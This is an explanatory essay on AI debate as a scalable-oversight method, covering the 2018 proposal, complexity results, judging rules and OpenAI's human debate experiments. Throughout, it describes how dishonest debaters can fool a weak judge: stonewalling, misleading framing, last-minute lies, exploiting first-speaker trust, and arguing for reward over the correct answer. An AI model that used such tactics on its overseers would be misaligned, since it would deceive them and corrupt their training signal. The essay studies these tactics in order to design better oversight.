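# How human judges should decide AI debates they cannot fully check

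## What an AI debate asks of its judge

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question, and a judge reads the exchange and decides which of them won. The judge is a person in the original proposal and a weaker AI model in many of the experiments since. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. It relies on the assumption that deciding who won an argument is easier than working out the answer.

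The need for such a method comes from how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and developers train the first model to score well. This depends on people being able to recognize a good output. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training produces models that merely sound truthful. Checking also gets harder as tasks get more complex, as Bridgers, Jain and colleagues note in *Human AI complementarity*. Mathematicians already face a mild form of the problem. According to Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), AI is making papers less work to produce, while refereeing them still takes a lot of work.

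### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts by ordering tasks by difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks. A person cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge them on sight. In harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, and it would help to have a second AI point the flaw out. But the alleged flaw may be bogus, so someone has to respond to it, and that response may have a flaw of its own. The exchange becomes a debate if it continues long enough.

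In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries only to maximise its chance of winning. The judge also needs a judging rule, which sets the grounds for awarding the win. Irving and colleagues gave this as an example: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Later researchers have proposed several alternatives.

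A judge who could recognise true statements unaided would hardly need the debate, so the rule relies on the opposing debater to expose false ones. Irving and colleagues rest the whole scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," though they wrote that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Where it does hold, the judge only has to notice that one debater has exposed a falsehood and that the other has no good reply.

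"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, answering a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska," and a judge who sees only that answer can't tell whether a better one exists. Bob answers "Bali," which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The judge had not thought of passports and now favours Alaska. Then Bob points out that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge favours Bali again. The judge never has to compare all the possible destinations. The debate ends when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge feeling sure is not enough to end it, because the judge could have felt sure after the second or third statement, and each time the next reply would have removed the reason.

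Judging a debate requires dropping some ordinary habits. If Alice answers Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then says "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she loses even if Hawaii is better than both, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and she has abandoned her claim. A debater also loses if one flaw is exposed, however convincing their other points were. Irving and colleagues expected judges to find this unnatural. A judge who has just watched Alice refute Bob's weaker point may go on believing his more emotional one, and explicit instructions might be needed to prevent that. These strict rules keep debates short. All the points and counterpoints relevant to a question form an enormous tree, and a debate follows one path through it. If strong opponents chose the path, its outcome is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can count the score in Go but not evaluate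 the moves can infer from one game between professionals which player is probably better.

### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues backed the proposal with an argument from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Their argument replaces the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. This is the usual formal definition of "quick." $H$ reads its input and outputs one bit, true or false.

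If $H$ has to answer a question $q$ unaided, it can handle the class of questions known as P. If a single AI supplies evidence $x$ for $H$ to check directly, $H$ can handle NP, the questions for which a correct "yes" has a quickly checkable proof, written $\exists x\, H(q,x)$. The standard example is whether any setting of its variables makes a long logical formula true. Finding such a setting may be very hard, but checking a proposed one is easy. With an opponent, the condition becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, which means Alice has a statement $x$ that survives every reply $y$ Bob could make. Each further turn adds another quantifier. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question and both sides play optimally, a judge limited to quick checks can decide any question in PSPACE. This is the class of all questions a computer can settle with a polynomial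 amount of memory, however long it runs.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can manage this. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and she says four below 8, which is correct, and three from 8 to 15, which is one too many. Bob points to the upper half. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob points to the second group. She splits that into one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob points to the last pair, and Alice has to name the prime, so she says 15. The judge sees that 15 is three times five, and Alice loses. The judge only had to add small numbers and check whether one number was prime. A range of $2^{100}$ numbers, which nobody could count one by one, would take about a hundred halvings. If Alice had told the truth, every split would have been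 correct and Bob would have had no error to point to. Researchers call this repeated narrowing to one disputed part "recursion".

The judge can decide a debate while reading very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that for any question a debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

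### What the result assumes about the judge

$H$ never makes a mistake, and the debaters know exactly how it will rule. The theorem also lets the theorist choose $H$ to suit the problem, but it gives no reason to think that a particular person with a particular instruction sheet behaves like the right $H$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduced how much the judge has to check, which makes each mistake more serious, because a verdict that depends on one small check is wrong whenever that check is wrong. Most later theory keeps the idealisation. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for instance, models human judgment as an oracle that returns yes or no to any question, and aims to consult it rarely. An exception is *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which covers a person questioning a single model. Its guarantees depend on an explicit bound on how often the person gets a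 check wrong.

The debaters are idealised too, with unlimited computing power and perfect play. In the original framework, the honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) set out to remove this requirement.

Irving and colleagues described the complexity arguments as "analogies only." They concluded that if judges are above some threshold of ability, debate is limited by the strength of the debaters, but nobody knows whether people are above that threshold. One of their worries was belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems true. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), conceded that humans "might simply be poor judges," even of the simplest facts left in dispute.

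### Why a judge cannot check a claim

A judge can be stuck for quite different reasons, and the literature often lets one stand in for another.

Sometimes a judge could settle a debate by looking at the evidence, but it is hidden or too big to take in, like a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky. Debaters can then reveal small pieces of it, as long as they cannot fake them. Irving and colleagues tested a toy version with programs as the debaters and an image classifier as the judge. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, committed to different labels, and took turns uncovering pixels, six in all. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but when an honest player and a liar picked the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of digits. The liar's wins were concentrated in false claims of 8 and 9, probably because players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player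 could not show the blank spot that would have ruled out an 8. Genuine evidence can also mislead in subtler ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines how the framing of truthful evidence affects an overseer's interpretation of it.

In other cases the judge sees everything but lacks the expertise to assess it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof in category theory, a very abstract part of mathematics. The debaters agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that she is wrong, because the last step is pure logic. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and it should, because much expert reasoning uses concepts that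 nobody knows how to reduce to a mechanical check.

An argument can also be too long for the judge. The judge may be able to follow every step but not the whole, as when a debate has a hundred statements and the judge can keep only three in mind at a time. In theory such a judge is still good enough, but Irving and colleagues suspected that real people who could consider so little at once would make more errors. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also treats a debate too long to follow as a separate danger from a lie too sophisticated to detect.

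These obstacles need different remedies, since a verified quotation helps a judge who has not seen the text but does little for one who has read it and not understood it. Hidden evidence is by far the easiest obstacle to create in a laboratory, and the 2018 paper openly recommended using it as a substitute, replacing a debater who "thinks better" than the judge with one who "knows more." Reviewing the experiments that followed, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can see the source text. They infer that some of the early gains came from debaters fetching evidence rather than from better checking.

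### How experimenters score a judge

Oversight matters most for questions that nobody knows the answer to, but nobody can tell whether a judge decided those questions well. Experimenters therefore use questions with a known answer, called the ground truth, and hide it from the judge. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual design, called sandwiching, in which experimenters give non-experts an AI and an oversight method and test whether they perform as well as experts. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. With two options, guessing is right 50% of the time.

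Judges' accuracy in debates means little without a comparison, and the standard one is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions, but there is no opposing expert. Experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. In Michael and colleagues' study, which used human experts, human judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that consultancy is structured like the everyday situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

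Consultancy is a harsh version of that situation, though. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of RLHF, and a real assistant is not told to defend a wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls it a probably weak baseline and also tests open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If debate beats ordinary consultancy, that shows an opponent helps against an AI that may be lying, but not that the judge does better than with no help from an AI. This is why Kenton and colleagues also had their judges answer the questions directly.

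### The two jobs of a verdict

A verdict can help find the right answer now, or it can serve as a reward that shapes how the debaters argue in future. The 2018 proposal was mainly about the reward. Irving and colleagues wrote that once training is over, there is no need to hold the debate, and the system can just state its answer.

A way of judging can be accurate and still provide a poor training signal. Imagine an AI that answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly, and a judge who endorses everything it says. The judge is 90% accurate, but the verdicts are useless for training because the ten wrong answers receive the same reward as the right ones. A stricter judge who rejects all ten wrong answers, along with 15 of the right ones, is only 85% accurate, but every rewarded answer is correct. Elasky and colleagues argue that endorsing a wrong answer is the worse error because it teaches a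 model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

Kenton and colleagues found something close to the endorse-everything judge in their experiments, which used AI models as judges. In open consultancy, the consultant was equally persuasive whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer, so training on those verdicts would risk amplifying the consultant's mistakes. When an opponent argued against the first debater, the judges did slightly worse than in consultancy if that debater had chosen correctly, and much better if it had not.

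A judge can also make the opposite trade, giving up an answer to protect the debaters' incentive to argue honestly. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that the opponent has exposed, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. Under that instruction, a debater with the correct answer can lose for making one dishonest argument for it. This makes the instruction a poor way to settle the question being debated, though it may be a good way to train debaters.

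*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that most theory has dealt with checking answers and neglected teaching. Training may fail to find an honest debater's winning strategy even when one exists. In the paper's model, the debaters do not know how the judge decides and have to learn it from successive verdicts. The paper proves that on some problems a learner with a faultless judge can limit itself to $d$ mistakes in total, whereas $k$ corrupted verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to $d \times k$. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees correct labels apart from $k$ bad ones, the bad labels add roughly $k$ mistakes plus a smaller term. On the problems in the proof, a judge who is wrong in 2% of debates could therefore train a debater that is wrong far more often. These are worst-case constructions,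 and training on real debates may be less sensitive to the judge's errors.

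## Rules for deciding between claims the judge cannot verify

The sample rule in the 2018 proposal, that the most useful true statement wins, does not specify how judges should treat a statement they cannot check. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, a question posted on the AI Alignment Forum, Abram Demski (2020) considered several more definite rules and found a problem with each.

Demski wanted three things from a rule. Truthful arguing should be an equilibrium, meaning neither debater could do better by switching strategies. The rule should push debaters towards that equilibrium while they still argue badly. A real person with some coaching has to be able to follow the rule, whether the debaters are poor or very good.

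Suppose a judge can add two numbers but no more, and wants the total of a long list. In Demski's example, one debater (call her Alice) says the total is 92. The other (Bob) says it is 91, with the first half of the list adding up to 50 and the second half to 41. Demski gives no list, so suppose it is 12, 9, 17, 12, 8, 15, 7 and 11, which makes Bob right. The judge can confirm that 50 and 41 make 91, but not that the first four numbers make 50. If Alice disputes the 50, Bob splits it into 21 and 29. If she then disputes the 21, the judge adds 12 and 9 and sees that Bob was right. This is the same recursion that caught the false count of primes. Eight numbers take two splits, and 1,024 numbers take nine. But the method works only if debaters split their totals and challenge each other's false splits, so a good judging rule has to reward both.

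### Voting for the likelier answer

The obvious rule is to vote for whichever debater seems more likely to be right. Demski calls this the judge's honest strategy and thinks people often confuse it with rules that work better.

Early in training, neither debater is reliable. Bob's 50 and 41 are no more believable than Alice's 92, and her complaints about them are no more believable either. The judge has no reason to change their mind, so Bob gains nothing by splitting his total. The judge also can't reward Bob for arguing in the right way, since the rule is only about who has the right answer. Exposing a lie doesn't help Bob much, because when both debaters make many mistakes, one of Alice's is weak evidence that his total is correct.

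Late in training, the judge can trust the first speaker too much. Suppose Alice answers first and Bob has to give a different answer. Once Alice is good, she takes the true answer and leaves Bob to defend a false one, and the judge comes to expect this. To use invented figures, if the first speaker is right in 95 debates out of 100, the judge starts at 19 to 1 in Alice's favour. Bob then exposes a slip in her argument of a kind that occurs in 10% of the debates where she is right and 60% of those where she is wrong. Her odds fall by a factor of six, to 19 to 6, which still leaves a 76% chance that she is right. An honest judge therefore votes for Alice, and she isn't penalised for the slip. Demski concluded that past some point the training signal gets worse as the debaters get more truthful. A dishonest first speaker can also exploit the judge's trust by giving an answer with no argument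 and calling every objection a lie.

A judge who refuses to trust either debater does no better, because the transcript then contains only unsupported subtotals and a few sums of pairs, which aren't enough to determine the total. Demski agreed that a moderately trusting judge might do better, but wanted to see the argument for it.

Much of the discussion was about removing the first speaker's advantage. The debaters could answer simultaneously, but two copies of one neural network will often give the same answer, which leaves the judge nothing to decide. Rohin Shah, another participant, suggested drawing new answers until they differ. Demski worried that this could take a great many draws, and that the right answer might be rare among them. Another option is not to tell the judge who answered first, but the debaters might argue about that too. Alice could say, for example, that 91 looks like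 a number someone picked to be close to hers. Demski preferred Scott Garrabrant's idea of having the debaters defend two unrelated claims and attack the weak points in each other's case. The judge then doesn't have to work out whether two answers conflict. The drawback is that the system learns to defend claims, not to answer questions, so its users have to rephrase their questions as claims.

Vanessa Kosoy's simpler remedy was to ask yes-or-no questions and assign each debater a side. If the question is whether the total is 91, one debater argues yes and the other no, whatever the truth is, so the judge has no reason to favour either in advance. Kosoy thought judges should then just give their honest opinion. To make up for the limited feedback early on, developers could first train the system on human debates, or let it observe people until it can predict how they judge. Kosoy also suggested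 basing rewards on the judge's probabilities. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used a similar setup with human judges. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debated a claim for three rounds, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false, and the judges recorded their own verdict and confidence before and after the debate.

Demski agreed that assigning sides greatly reduces the problem. But it also means giving up the hope that training makes both debaters truthful, because one of them has to argue for the false side. The method then depends on whether enough debate usually exposes that side. Demski also relayed Misha Yagudin's objection that few questions are truly binary, since the right answer is often "it depends."

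Assigning sides doesn't solve the problem in the adding example. The judge now starts at even odds but still has no reason to believe that the first four numbers add up to 50. This did not trouble Kosoy, who doubted that debate could handle arguments too large to explain to a person. Kosoy thought debate could still be worth having for answers people could follow in full, because an AI finds them so much faster. Christiano wrote that he mostly cared about the ambitious version, in which debate handles the larger arguments too. The honest verdict looks defensible if Kosoy is right about what debate is for, but inadequate if Christiano is.

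### A flawless judge who sees part of the evidence

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked out what happens when a judge follows the honest rule perfectly but runs out of patience before seeing everything. In their "feature debate," the world is an endless list of facts, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for a quantity $f$ that depends on them. Both debaters know all the facts. They state answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ simultaneously and then take turns revealing one fact at a time, until each has revealed $N$. The model leaves out lies about single facts, on the grounds that the opponent would point them out and the judge could check. The judge starts with the correct probabilities, updates them without error, and ends up with an expected value $\hat f$ for the answer. The debater who answered $a_1$ receives

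$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$$

and the opponent receives the negative of this. Each debater therefore wants the judge's final belief to land close to its own answer and far from the other one.

A debater's best answer is a forecast of what the judge will end up believing. The formula does not include the truth $f$, so this forecast matches $f$ only if the debate leads the judge to it. Kovařík and Carey proved that it does whenever $f$ depends on at most $N$ facts, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If $f$ depends on even one more fact, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

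Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" only if ten safety checks all passed, and they did. The judge initially gives each check an independent 50% chance of having passed, so "yes" starts with a probability of $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Each debater has five turns. The honest debater answers 1 and reveals five passes, while the dishonest debater answers 0 and uses its turns on facts unrelated to the checks. Five checks remain unseen, so the judge ends at $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, about 3%, and the honest debater's payoff is $1/32 - 31/32$, or roughly $-0.94$. This happens even though neither debater lied and the judge made no mistake. Debaters trained on such verdicts would learn to answer "about 3%." With nine turns each, the judge would reach 50%, and with ten, the judge would be certain of "yes." The debater arguing "yes" also has a much harder task, since a single failed check would have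 been enough to prove "no."

Adding up a list is more like another of Kovařík and Carey's cases, where the question is whether an odd number of the facts have the value 1. Any unseen fact could flip the answer, so a judge who thinks 0 and 1 equally likely stays at 50% until the last fact is revealed. A judge who expects 1s to be rare does worse. This judge is confident after every turn, but each newly revealed 1 reverses the belief, so whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest checking whether reversing the order of speaking changes the payoffs. If it changes them a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. They also show that a debater can stall by revealing an unlikely problem that happens to have an equally unlikely fix, which the honest side must then use one or more turns to reveal.

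Judges do better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. The strengths of the arguments, measured as changes in the logarithm of the odds, then add up, and the order of speaking doesn't matter. The judge can still go wrong if one side has many modest arguments and the other has a few strong ones. Suppose each debater can present two arguments and the judge starts at even odds. The false side has two arguments worth 1 unit each, and the true side has ten worth half a unit each. The judge hears 1 unit for the true side and 2 against, and gives it a 27% chance of being right. After hearing all the evidence, 5 units against 2, the judge would have given it 95%.

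Feature debate leaves out the kind of claim the adding example needs. Bob's answer of 50 summarises four numbers, but in feature debate he could only read out one number at a time. Kovařík and Carey thought such high-level claims were probably critical to debate's success, because a false one commits a debater to further claims that the opponent can test, but they left them to future work. They analysed how far judges get if they believe only what they have seen, which isn't far for a long list of numbers.

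### Letting unanswered claims stand

To get further, judges have to give some credit to claims that nobody has verified, and competitive debating has long had a rule for this. Under the *General Debate Judge Guide*, written for school tournaments in the United States, judges treat a "dropped" argument, one the other team failed to answer, as true even if they disagree with it. A team that doesn't answer at its first opportunity cannot do so later, though dropping one argument doesn't by itself lose the round. Because the students did not choose their side, the guide leaves it to their opponents to point out that side's flaws.

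The World Universities Debating Championship has a milder rule. Judges following its *WUDC Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) credit an unrebutted claim unless it is wildly implausible or contradictory, but they give it only the weight it had when the speaker made it, so they don't treat a plausible claim as fact just because the other side didn't answer it.

The stronger version of the rule breaks the deadlock over adding. Bob's 50 and 41 now count as established unless Alice answers them, so she can't just repeat her 92. Demski considered this version and dismissed it in two sentences as a reward for getting the last word, which was a little quick given that benefit. But early in training, the rule rewards making claims and answering them whether or not they are true. If Alice splits 92 into 51 and 41, and Bob is not yet good enough to notice that the 51 is wrong, her total stands and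 she learns that false splits win.

Late in training, both debaters answer every claim they can, so the result depends on claims made too late to answer. Alice can wait until her final turn to claim that the last four numbers add up to 42. The organisers of the world championship forbid the last opposition speaker to introduce new arguments, and when a team had no chance to reply to an argument, judges estimate how well it would have held up against a reply. Neither rule works well in the adding example. Alice doesn't need a new argument, since flatly denying Bob's 41 counts as a reply, and a judge who can't add four numbers can't estimate how a claim about their sum would have held up. Demski suggested ending debates at random, with the same chance of stopping after every turn, so that debaters can't safely lie on any turn, though some debates will still end right after a lie.

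A judge could instead presume the opposite and count an unsupported claim against whoever makes it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which uses AI judges (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback), applies a version of this rule to mathematics. In one of its prompts, the judge marks a solution incorrect if it relies on an advanced theorem without a complete proof, partly because the debater may have invented the theorem. Facts taught in an ordinary undergraduate degree need no proof. This rule seems sensible when the judge can read a whole proof. But in the adding example Bob would lose, because the only full proof of his 50 is an addition the judge can't do.

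### The first falsehood loses

Under another rule, which Demski took from the holiday example in the 2018 proposal, the first debater to say something false loses. In that example, Alice loses as soon as she switches from Alaska to Hawaii. A statement counts as false if the judge comes to think it is wrong, perhaps with the help of the opponent's arguments. If neither debater says anything false, the judge votes for the more likely answer.

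Early in training, this rule fixes the main weakness of the honest verdict. A debater wins by exposing a lie, even one that had little bearing on the answer, so debaters should learn to stay honest for longer and longer. But a debater with the right answer can lose over a single slip, as with Irving and colleagues' instruction to punish misleading behaviour.

Demski liked the rule at first, but then wrote a mock debate to show how it fails. Alice says 92, and when Bob asks for support, she replies that she has no incentive to give any. Bob says 91 and gives its two halves. Alice calls him a liar, and when he asks her to show where he went wrong, she replies that the rules don't require her to. The judge can't establish that either of them said something false, so the judge picks the likelier answer, which is Alice's because first speakers are usually right. Every further statement gives the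 opponent something to attack, so debaters late in training would learn to say as little as possible. Assigning sides would remove Alice's advantage, but the verdict would then be random, and Bob would still have no reason to split his answer.

The rule fails because the judge considers only the evidence in a debater's arguments, and so cannot reason that Alice would have refuted the 50 if it were wrong.

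### Trust that depends on the time left

The next day, Christiano answered Demski with a rule that lets judges reason this way. How much they believe an unchallenged claim depends on how much debate was left to challenge it. If no time remains, judges give their best guess from what they have read. If the limit is $N+1$ and nobody challenges anything, they assume that each debater could have defended each of its statements in a debate of length $N$. If someone challenges a claim, the rest of the debate focuses on that claim. The rules OpenAI was using at the end of 2019, described in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, handled challenges the same way.

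Suppose the list has 1,024 numbers and Bob states the totals of its two halves. Tracing a lie about one half from 512 numbers down to two takes eight more splits. If there is time for all eight and a capable Alice lets both totals pass, her silence is good evidence that they are right. If there is time for only three, a challenge would end at a block of 64 numbers, which the judge can't add, so her silence is very weak evidence. Christiano said explicitly that a debater who says "X because Y and Z" with no time left should get credit only if Y, Z and the step to X are all self-evident.

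Alice can also no longer stonewall. Christiano wrote that if one debater justifies an answer and the other neither justifies their own nor challenges that justification, the one who justified wins. Alice therefore has to split her 92, which exposes a false half, or attack one of Bob's halves, which are both true. This is the only one of the four rules that rewards Bob for splitting without also rewarding Alice for her last-minute lie.

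The rule starts from a false assumption, as Christiano acknowledged. Early in training, opponents miss many errors, so false claims go unchallenged and dishonest splits will win for a while. Christiano expected this to correct itself as opponents learned that challenging false claims is rewarded. Late in training, the rule should give the same verdict as the judge's honest opinion, because a judge who knows that debate works will sincerely believe the answer that survives it.

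A dishonest debater's best hope is an argument that never reaches a claim the judge can check. Demski pointed out that the debater could argue in a circle longer than the debate, or keep supporting each claim with another until time runs out. Christiano replied that the judge will be very unsure about the last claim in such an argument, and therefore about every claim that depends on it, so the argument won't persuade. This seems right for an ideal judge, but a person would find it hard to keep discounting a fluent argument because of a doubt many steps down.

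The rule is also incomplete. Christiano noted that even at the end of training, silence shows only that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge. When two rival answers are both defensible at a given length, what a judge may infer about the truth is, in his words, "basically the open research question." A judge therefore knows that trust should grow with the time left, but not how fast. Demski asked more than once for a full set of instructions, but Christiano did not think the lack of precision on this point was holding the work back. Judges in OpenAI's experiments were given a much simpler instruction, which was to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable. The debater whose arguments were simple enough to settle in the time available usually won.

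Formal work has since made more progress on the equilibrium than on the judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a protocol with worst-case guarantees for a restricted class of problems. It uses the stronger standard that arguing honestly must be a debater's best strategy whatever the opponent does. This result addresses only the first of Demski's requirements.

### Judges who can be fooled or talked round

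Demski later proposed a rule that doesn't require the judge to trust unseen support. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the judge assesses each turn on its merits, as if no reply to it were coming. A debater who convincingly refutes the previous turn gets 1 point, and the debater they refute loses 2. A debater who concedes or fails to convince the judge gets nothing.

The points are uneven so that a beaten debater will concede. Let $p$ be the chance that the debate stops after any given turn, and suppose that the opponent refutes every false reply if the debate continues. If a refutation took away only 1 point, a false reply would gain 1 point and then lose it with probability $1-p$, for an expected gain of $p$, so lying would always beat conceding. With a penalty of 2, the expected result is $1 - 2(1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is a loss as long as $p$ is below one half.

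The same penalty can discourage an honest debater from refuting a lie. Anyone who does so risks a plausible but false counter-refutation, and if the chance of that is above one half, the debater does better on average by letting the lie stand. Shah argued in the comments that if every honest argument has some convincing false reply, the game doesn't distinguish honesty from dishonesty, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski conceded that the claimed benefit of uneven points needed "some pretty weird assumptions under which debate looks pretty doomed overall."

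The rule doesn't help with addition either, since a judge who evaluates Bob's answer of 50 on its merits still has to add four numbers. Demski accepted this. Under this rule, debate protects judges from bad arguments but doesn't extend what they can check. In terms of the complexity result, it lets them decide problems in NP rather than all those in PSPACE.

These rules work only if judges follow them. Joe Collman, in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, doubts that judges would do so when the debaters are extremely capable. In his example, the debaters are asked for 2 + 2. Alice says 4. Bob instead describes a workable plan for reducing the risk of human extinction, and argues that rewarding such answers will do far more good than rewarding correct sums. A judge who cares about consequences may well agree. One commenter objected that the judge could mark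 4 as correct and use Bob's plan anyway, but Collman's argument depends on the verdict's effect on training, which gives Bob a reason to ask for the win too. Collman thought that limiting debates to yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions would remove the problem in practice, because Bob could not offer a plan as his answer. But sometimes the only safe answer is that the question rests on a misunderstanding, and neither debater can give that answer in this format.

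## Judging one small disputed claim instead of the whole debate

Christiano's rule covers how far the judge should trust an unchallenged claim, but not how debaters make and challenge claims or what the judge reads at the end. Christiano, Beth Barnes, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving had already worked out much of the rest at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 by running debates between people. Their *Writeup* describes the rules they had reached by the end of that year and the failures that led to them.

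Two people who understood a problem well stood in for the AIs. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. A judge who understood the problem less well had to pick the correct answer. The team reasoned that if laypeople judging a debate can't get good answers out of a physicist who wants to win, they probably can't get them out of an AI with superhuman knowledge of physics.

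Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The team had also tried hiding a text from the judge, but settled on physics partly because its concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to judges. Good questions were hard to find. For one about slinkies, the toy springs, videos showed what happens, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation. For others, the team noticed a reasonable case for a second answer only while constructing the dishonest argument.

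### Why free-form debates failed

In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with how accurate they were before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed. The team then brought in very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters, and even they didn't reliably find the right answer after about an hour on a debate.

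The dishonest debater could often avoid the weak part of the argument. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to know what "the density varying" meant and asked an unrelated question. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections a debater had answered. Many debates turned into two people repeating slightly different versions of their best point.

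Dishonest debaters also gained control of how the judge thought about the problem by breaking it down in the wrong way. They then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking such a case than when they presented their own.

Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, why a more careful reader would not have solved this problem. If two physicists each say that the other's argument contains a flaw, a listener who knows no physics can't tell which alleged flaw to look into. The debaters can tell, so Barnes wanted rules that used their knowledge to direct the judge's attention.

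The team aimed for more than 90% correct verdicts, with judges taking at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide. It set the target this high because debate is supposed to give honesty a systematic advantage, and a small but statistically significant gain over a baseline would not show that. Checking for near-perfect results was also quicker than collecting enough verdicts for a statistical comparison. In Michael and colleagues' later debates, on a different task, human judges reached 84%, which would have missed the target.

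### How a round works

Under the new rules, both debaters write at the same time, so neither has the advantage of speaking first or last. Each states a position and supports it with two to four claims, using no more than 250 characters in total, or about two sentences. Then both raise objections, again simultaneously and with 250 characters each, either to a particular claim or to the way the claims support the conclusion. Because both have to build a case as well as attack one, it is harder for either to control the framing.

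Each debater then concedes or challenges every objection to their argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. A debater who challenges an objection agrees to let the whole debate depend on whether that objection is right. The next round is about one of the challenged objections, with one side defending the original claim and the other defending the objection. Whoever wins that round wins the debate, so a debater in trouble can't go back to an earlier point that sounded better. The team had not decided how to choose among several challenged objections, so to be conservative, it let the dishonest debater choose.

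The debate ends when it reaches a fixed number of rounds or when no challenged objections remain. The judge receives the transcript of every round but rules only on the last one, using the earlier rounds to work out what its terms mean. If the judge decides that the claim with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone, the debater who raised the objection wins.

The *Writeup* illustrates this with the number of primes up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims there are nine, with five up to 10 and four above it. Bob, who is honest, objects that there are only four up to 10. Alice challenges his objection, so the next round is about the primes up to 10. She now says there are three up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and Bob objects that there is only one from 6 to 10. In the last round, the judge has to check only the numbers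 from 6 to 10. The only prime there is 7, so Bob wins the whole debate.

### One debater is honest

The team told judges to assume that at least one debater never lied or misled. A debater lost if the judge found compelling evidence that they had lied or misled. If both debaters accepted a claim, the judge could take it as true. This last instruction differs importantly from the first-falsehood rule that Demski later rejected, because it lets the judge rely on claims that nobody has shown to be true.

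Judges needed a further instruction for debates that ended early because no challenged objection was left. They were to assume that any conceded objection would more likely than not have held up if debated, and that the remaining claims had no obvious flaw the judges would have recognised.

The team thought it could be much harder to weigh the overall strength of two arguments than to look for evidence of a lie. To weigh two explanations of why ice floats, a judge has to decide how much each consideration matters, which takes much of the physics the judge doesn't know. But a lie can be much smaller than the argument it supports, so if Bob can trace Alice's wrong answer to one simple false statement, the judge needs to understand only that statement. The honesty assumption then gives the judge a reason to reject her answer without understanding the rest of the problem.

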